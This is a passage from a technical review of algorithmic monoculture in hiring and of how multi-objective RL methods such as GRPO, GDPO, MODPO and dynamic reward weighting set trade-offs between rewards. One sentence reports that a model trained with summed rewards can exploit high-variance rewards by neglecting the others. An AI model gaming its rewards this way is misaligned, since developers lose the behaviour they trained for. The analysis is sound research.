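where fᵢ is the failure rate of system i. Suppose three systems each reject 20% of applicants. With independent errors, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. If the systems are identical, all three reject the same 20%, which is 25 times as many. Each employer sees a rejection rate of 20% in both cases, so checking one system at a time can't reveal the difference.

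The ratio is hard to compare across settings. Three identical systems that each reject half of applicants have a ratio of only 4, because 50% of applicants are rejected by all three, four times the 12.5% expected if the decisions were independent. The ratio can also be high when nobody has made an error. Suppose 10% of applicants lack a required licence and all three systems reject them, while each system independently rejects one in nine of the others. Each system then rejects 20% of applicants. About 10.1% are rejected by all three, nearly 13 times the 0.8% expected under independence, but almost all of them lack the licence and should not have been hired.

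Another objection, from Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many people end up jobless. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out either way, because a firm whose first choice is gone hires somebody else. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, and may or may not concentrate the exclusion on one social group. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it is less reassuring to someone who stays jobless year after year because of the same mistaken score.

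### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this with real job applications in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Their data come from pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and then uses a model for each position to decide whether to recommend them. Between 2018 and 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications to 156 employers through pymetrics. The models did not recommend 41.8% of the applications, and Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections.

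Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used a baseline that allows rejection rates to differ between positions, and it is also significantly lower than what they observed.

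Part of the reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. The company's models differ, but one unlucky session affects every application made in that time. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, including models for positions the applicants had never applied to, and every applicant passed at least 52. Applying more widely therefore helps, but in a simulation people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

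For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections was almost exactly what it would be if each firm had decided independently. They suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment's designers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which gave the firms little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in quality, so separate human recruiters would probably also reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

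### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers who buy language models from different companies may still get similar judgements, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer is clearly wrong. On one benchmark with 71 models, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

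Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two strangers might choose the same one. Better models also agree more often when wrong, which is more worrying. On the first benchmark, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often when wrong. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the second benchmark, accuracy added 5.0 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

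*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have a correlation of 1, with no bias in common. So these correlations don't measure how much the models share beyond the difficulty of predicting the events.

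*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models from ten providers before and after post-training (supervised tuning and reinforcement learning). In each test, a model chose between two invented job applicants. Bone and colleagues changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age, and repeated every choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

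| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Excluded, least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Excluded, most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the overall rise to the models becoming better at picking the stronger applicant. The study's design makes this hard to judge, because the exclusion rate can rise when judgement improves. Ten models choosing by coin toss would exclude about 1% of applicants, while ten perfect judges would exclude half, because the weaker applicant in each pair would always lose. Better judgement can't explain the gap between age groups, since the applicants' qualifications were the same in every version.

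### Code that looks more alike

When people rely on similar models, their work may become more alike too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. That suggests variety would fall if models replaced people, but it doesn't show what happens when people use models as tools.

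Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined programs submitted to data-science contests on Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. When a program needed a starting value for its random numbers, contestants increasingly chose 42, an old programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's novel. Submissions to the same contest also grew more alike in wording, as measured by short sequences of code. But Burtch found no evidence that they grew more alike in purpose and approach, which a second measure, based on embeddings, was meant to capture.

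A change in style shouldn't be read as a change in ideas, but this result doesn't show that ideas won't become more alike. Kaggle contestants have a reason to look for unusual methods because they're trying to outscore one another, but someone writing an essay or a cover letter may not. Embeddings can also miss a real change in approach, because submissions to one contest all address the same problem. Burtch compared periods rather than assigning people to use a model or work without one, so other changes in programming may have influenced both results.

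### Two varied models with the same gaps

Suppose two companies each use a method such as DARLING or IPS to train a model that gives five metaphors about time, each 20% of the time. If both models give the same five, two random users have a 20% chance of getting the same metaphor, whether or not they use the same company's model. The second model adds no variety, because it omits every metaphor that the first omits.

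If the second company's model used a different five metaphors, the probability would fall to 10% for users split evenly between the companies, and people would encounter ten metaphors instead of five. Every measure of variety within a model would give the same result in both cases. Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar answers, which suggests that the first case, where both models use the same five metaphors, is closer to the present situation.

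Even if firms rank candidates identically, they make different hires, because once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next has to choose someone else. In writing, by contrast, a million people can use the same river metaphor at once. Hedden and Raghavan's argument that the number of people left out stays the same therefore doesn't carry over to ideas.

Variety within a model can still help if a system makes a fresh choice for each user. In the hiring example, suppose the algorithm drew a new ranking for each firm, just as accurate as before but with independent errors. The two firms would then hire the excellent candidate about 93% of the time, more often than under any arrangement in the table. But this only corrects errors that change between draws. If a model has learned to undervalue older applicants, it will tend to do so in every ranking.

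For distributional pluralism, agreement between models may be the goal. Two models that match a town's 60/30/10 split of opinion on phones in schools should give each answer in the same shares. The danger is that both developers use the same survey and it left out a question or a group of residents.

### What would make systems differ, and at what cost

Bone and colleagues recommend that companies create their own post-training data instead of using the same public datasets. This is plausible, because the ten models agreed much more after post-training. The average correlation between two models' choices, with the effects of race, gender and age averaged out, rose by 0.377. But models that choose more randomly also agree less, and an employer gains nothing from that kind of disagreement. Bone and colleagues haven't tested whether separate data would keep the useful differences.

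Having more developers may do little to reduce sameness if they use similar data and work towards similar benchmarks. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random ranking would have reduced that to 0.3%, but it would also have given interviews to many unsuitable people.

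Giving hiring algorithms different information is more promising than using different brands of algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan imagine one algorithm that supplements applicants' CVs with a personality test and another that uses social media instead. Each could identify candidates whom the other misses. Different objectives could have a similar effect for writing, for example if one developer gave more weight to clarity and another to originality. The studies described here have not shown that either idea works.

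Variety also has a drawback if it means using worse models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm could hire one person, and compared the hires with human ratings of how well applicants fitted the jobs. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from five companies. These models agreed with one another more than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

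Pooling avoids this choice, at least for accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and gave each firm an independent, noisy estimate of every candidate's value. Hiring was worst when all firms shared one such estimate, better when each used its own, and best when every firm used the average of all the estimates. Averaging works well here because the errors are independent. With 25 firms, it reduces the typical error to a fifth of its size. Language models' errors aren't independent, so pooling their estimates should help less.

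A pooled ranking is still a single ranking. It may be the most accurate way to choose a surgeon, but averaging several models' preferences doesn't help a writer who wants an unusual metaphor. Even in hiring, a shared system can stop learning about candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile, the platform may rank it lower and never collect the evidence that the person was good. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but not a decisive one.

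## How the cases set and check the trade-off between objectives

A developer who wants answers to be both good and varied, or to suit people with different tastes, has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. Firms that pool their estimates of job applicants don't face this choice, because they all want an accurate ranking. MODPO sets the trade-off with an explicit weight. In other methods it is implicit in a multiplication, a threshold or a list of categories, but it matters just as much.

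### The four metaphors under different rules

In the earlier example, the river scored 0.90, the reworded river 0.88, the weaver 0.80 and the nonsense 0.20. Each river differs from two-thirds of the other responses, while the weaver and the nonsense differ from all of them. Here are the totals under several ways of combining quality and difference:

| Rule | River | River, reworded | Weaver | Nonsense |
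|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × difference | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Quality + 1 × difference | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Quality + 3 × difference | 2.90 | 2.88 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Quality + 3 × difference, gate at 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| Quality + 3 × difference, gate at 0.85 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the weaver first and the nonsense last. Adding them with a weight of 1 gives the same order, but with a weight above 2.1 the nonsense ranks above both rivers. With a weight below 0.3, the weaver no longer ranks above the river.

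A quality gate at 0.5 keeps the nonsense answer last, whatever weight diversity gets. A gate at 0.85 also excludes the weaver answer, and it rewards the two river answers for being different, mostly from answers that get no credit themselves. MoDA would avoid the mistake with the river answers because it compares each response with its nearest neighbour, and those two are nearly identical, but the weaver answer would still get no reward for being different.

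Multiplying an answer's score by its difference from the others builds in a weight, an exponent of 1 on the difference. This is a sensible default, but a developer could choose another. With an exponent of 1, an answer that differs from all the others ranks above the river answer, which scores 0.90, if it scores more than 0.60. Squaring the difference would lower that threshold to 0.40, and an exponent above about 3.7 would rank even the nonsense answer above the river answer.

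Li and colleagues found that adding quality and difference did nearly as well as multiplying them, once they had put both on the same scale. This may be because rescaling adjusts the weight on difference to suit each group. In the metaphor example, dividing each measure by its standard deviation within the group gives difference a weight of 1.73, inside the safe range of 0.3 to 2.1. If a poor metaphor scoring 0.70 replaces the nonsense, the safe range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6. The quality scores are then closer together, so the weight falls to 0.47, which is still inside the range.

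Inverse probability scaling makes each answer's share of the output proportional to its reward. If each wording counts separately, the two wordings of the river comparison get 64% of the output. If they count as one answer scoring 0.90, they get 47%. With a hundred wordings counted separately, the river would get 99%. Grouping too coarsely gives the nonsense too large a share, 18% if the river and the weaver count as a single "sensible comparison". How to group answers is therefore a value judgement, because a poet may care about wording that a person looking for ideas would ignore.

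An archive with one cell per image keeps the better river answer, the weaver answer and the nonsense answer. Answers are compared only with others that use the same image, so the archive needs no rule for how much quality to give up for a new image. Whoever picks answers from the archive has to decide that instead.

### Who sets the exchange rate

| Method | Where the exchange rate sits | Who sets it | What a user can change |
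|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Weight on each objective | Developer | The weight, if the developer offers several models |
| DARLING | Product of quality and difference; the classifier that groups answers | Developer and the people who labelled pairs | Nothing |
| MoDA | Quality threshold; weight on difference | Developer | Whether to use the roles, if the product allows it |
| MARA | Quality threshold | Developer | Nothing |
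| Inverse probability scaling | Zero of the scoring scale; rule for counting repeats | Developer | Nothing |
| MAP-Elites | Descriptor and cell size | Designer, a language model, or people who compare examples | Which stored solution to take |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Definition of the groups; zero of each group's scores | Developer and a clustering algorithm | Nothing |
| Overton pluralism | List of reasonable views | Developer, perhaps with polls or experts | Nothing |
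| Steerable pluralism | Range of views the model can adopt | Developer | Which view to hear |
| Distributional pluralism | Reference population | Developer and whoever designed the survey | The population, if the model accepts a description of one |

A user can always ask for something different in a prompt, but in most rows the trade-off is fixed before the user arrives. It can also be hard for a developer to see. MoDA's quality reward, as *Forty Shades of Blue* defines it, is

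μ · tanh((score − threshold)/σ), where σ = γ · (average score − lowest score)

The averages and lowest scores come from the original model's five responses, and the developer chooses μ and γ. In the earlier example, the original scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the threshold is 3.5. If γ is 1, improving an answer's score from 3.5 to 5 adds 0.46μ to its reward, while improving it from 8 to 9.5 adds only 0.06μ. The weight on difference stays the same, so difference matters more relative to quality as the answers improve.

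### Several rewards in GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also change the trade-off between objectives. Developers who have several rewards usually add them up and then standardise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. With two right-or-wrong rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. The paper's method, also called GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch.

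*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, when GRPO adds rewards before standardising, all combinations with the same weighted total get the same advantage. Standardising each reward separately often distinguishes these combinations, but not always. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They say GDPO would give these responses nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are zero, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

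GDPO and GRPO assign different advantages when some rewards are harder to earn. Suppose one response is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and one is both wrong and too long. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the correct one 0.63 and the two short ones 0.37 each, because correctness is rarer in this group. Even with equal weights, then, the rarer success counts for more under GDPO.

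The scale of the rewards also affects the trade-off. According to *MO-GRPO* (2025), GRPO favours rewards with high variance, and a model can exploit this by neglecting the others. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a case where one reward influenced training about ten times as much as the other when the developers added the two before standardising them. Standardising each reward before adding them fixed this. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only the number that GRPO divides by, so that large, correlated rewards don't shrink every advantage in the group. It doesn't change the total reward, so the order of the responses within a group and the exchange rate between the rewards stay the same.

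In Liu and colleagues' main test of tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call outside programs correctly and in the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% on accuracy and 80.7% on format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they kept the summed reward but dropped the division, the model scored 0% on format. In DARLING, Li and colleagues found that dropping the division helped with chat answers but made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were right-or-wrong. The best method seems to depend on the rewards, so a developer can't safely copy it from another project.

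GDPO still applies each reward to a whole response, even if a checker examined only a few words of it. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) concentrate each reward on the tokens it concerns. To find those tokens, their method runs the model on its own response again, with and without the checker's information, and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token. They report faster training and better results on database queries, detailed instructions and tool use.

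### When lowering a weight does nothing

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

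They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. A calculation shows how an easy objective can still dominate after its weight is reduced. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct, and only one response, a correct one, is too long. Under GDPO, that response gets +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, because it is the only one to fail on length. Its weighted total is negative at length weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, so training makes this correct answer less likely. At 0.25, the total is just above zero. The real groups will have varied, but the calculation shows why a developer could halve a weight and see almost no effect.

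The solution they tested was to reward a short answer only if it is also correct. The table gives the results on AIME.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GDPO, the new rule raised accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points and allowed more long answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is between one and two problems. On the four other benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. With the new rule, lowering the length weight had a steadier effect, which may be more useful to developers than the gain in accuracy.

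### Strict priority

Under this rule, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one earns 1 and a correct short one earns 2. Liu and colleagues say this forces the model to maximise correctness first, which is true for a single answer but not for the average reward, which is what training maximises. A model that is always correct but always too long averages 1, while one that always writes short answers and is correct 60% of the time averages 1.2, so the less accurate model scores higher. With a length weight of 0.25 instead of 1, the short-answer model would have to be correct more than 80% of the time to score higher.

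Under strict priority, or lexicographic optimisation, no gain on another objective can justify a loss on the main one. For example, a company might maximise safety and use profit only to choose between equally safe options. If quality is scored in steps of 0.01 and difference from 0 to 1, a weight below 0.01 on difference gives quality strict priority when ranking individual answers.

If quality had strict priority, the weaver would lose to the river, because it scores lower and difference only breaks ties. A developer could treat scores within 0.10 of the best as tied, and the weaver would then win, but the 0.10 would set how much quality can be given up for difference. Strict priority for safety has a similar problem. If a refusal is always slightly safer than an answer, the model should refuse everything. Developers usually want answers that are "safe enough", which requires a threshold.

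### Checking a trade-off with hypervolume

Researchers often compare methods with several objectives by their hypervolume, a single number for a whole set of options. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, define it as the volume of the region that the options dominate, bounded below by a reference point r:

HV(A; r) = volume of all points x with rⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ aⱼ on every objective j, for at least one option a in A

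With two objectives, an option covers the rectangle between the reference point and its scores. From the reference point (0, 0), an option worth (4, 1) covers 4 × 1 = 4, and one worth (2, 3) covers 2 × 3 = 6. Moving the reference point to (0, −9) reverses their order, because the first option then covers 4 × 10 = 40 and the second covers 2 × 12 = 24. The rectangles overlap, so together the two options cover 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 from the first reference point and 40 + 24 − 20 = 44 from the second.

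Hypervolume ranks two options reliably when one is at least as good on every objective, because its rectangle then contains the other's and moving the reference point can't reverse their order. When each option is better at something, the reference point helps decide which one wins, so it works as another exchange rate between objectives. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example with two whole sets of options, where one set leads by 44 to 40 but trails by 48 to 49 after the reference point moves. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), the effect of the choice of reference point is hard to understand.

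A common rule sets the reference point slightly below the worst value on each objective, by a tenth of the range. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) applies this rule to the best options from a random search. For (4, 1) and (2, 3) alone, the rule gives a reference point of (1.8, 0.8), and each option covers an area of 0.44. A compromise at (3, 2) would cover 1.44, so this reference point strongly favours compromises. Options worse than the reference point on any objective add nothing to the score, and the paper warns that all but the best algorithm may score zero as a result.

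*The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) notes more generally that each measure of this kind favors some trade-offs over others, and that researchers should know which before choosing one. For a single option, hypervolume is the product of its gains over a reference point on each objective, so it can favor a compromise that no weighted sum would select. Measured from (0, 0), the mining company's mixed site, worth (4, 4), has a hypervolume of 16, while the two extreme sites each have a hypervolume of 0.

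However, hypervolume reflects variety only if one of the objectives measures it. If the objectives are clarity and originality, a hundred different metaphors with the same scores cover the same area as one.

### Adjusting weights during training

Lu and colleagues also use hypervolume to guide training. In their main experiments, Qwen3-8B had to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. In one method, a person sets the weights, and after each step the program checks how much hypervolume the latest model adds to the best earlier ones. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

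0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added hypervolume)

The multiplier is 0.5 if nothing has improved and approaches 2 after a large improvement. It applies to the weighted total, so it doesn't change the balance the person set between the objectives. Average results were better than with fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine settings, including one of the three that used GRPO. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels any multiplier applied to the whole group. Unless Lu and colleagues changed that step, the multiplier can't explain the GRPO gain. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, doesn't have that division, so its results are better evidence for the method.

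Their other method needs no weights from a person. It starts with equal weights and updates them by

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η · Iᵢ/μ), then rescales them to add up to 1

Here η and μ control the size of the update, and Iᵢ is the dot product of objective i's gradient with the sum of all the objectives' gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve an objective. An objective gains weight if the model can still improve a lot on it and if improving on it also helps with the others.

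With GRPO, this method matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights, at 83.6%, and cut the average answer from 831 tokens to 650. The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the weight it lost moved to accuracy, which was harder to learn. With another algorithm, RLOO, answers were shorter and clearer than under any fixed weights, but accuracy was one percentage point lower than under the best fixed weights.

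Nobody chose those final weights, and they depend on how the developer divides up the objectives. Suppose accuracy and clarity have the same gradient, and conciseness partly conflicts with both. If all three gradients have length 1 and the cosine between conciseness and each of the others is −0.5, then I is 1.5 for accuracy and clarity and 0 for conciseness. With η/μ = 0.5, one update moves the weights from a third each to 40% each for accuracy and clarity and 19% for conciseness. With only accuracy and conciseness, the weights would have stayed at 50% each. Adding a near-duplicate objective can therefore reduce the weight of a different one relative to the original, much as extra paraphrases can change the winner of a Borda count.

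The method also works best when the objectives conflict least. On two other models, where shorter answers were less accurate, Lu and colleagues found only limited gains. They leave open how to decide which objective should take priority when a conflict can't be avoided.

### Choosing before, during or after

A developer who chooses the weights before training needs only one training run, but has to state a preference without seeing the options. In the earlier MODPO example, the model switched from mostly detailed answers to mostly short ones near w = 2/3. A developer who picked 0.7 in advance would have no way of knowing how close it was to that switching point.

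A developer who sets the trade-off afterwards chooses between actual models or answers. The developer can train a separate model for each of several weightings of the objectives, merge models as in *Rewarded soups*, or train one model that takes the weights as part of its input. The number of separate models grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. At MODPO's four GPU hours per model, five objectives would take about 4,000 GPU hours, and someone would still have to compare the results.

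People can also take part while the search is running. They look at a few results, say what they would like more of, and get new ones to judge. This suits people who can't put a number on conciseness but can tell that a 41-word answer is too short and a 275-word answer too long. Of the methods in this field, QDHF comes closest to this, since it collects new human judgements as its images improve. But people judge only which images look alike, so QDHF doesn't measure how much quality they would give up for a different one.
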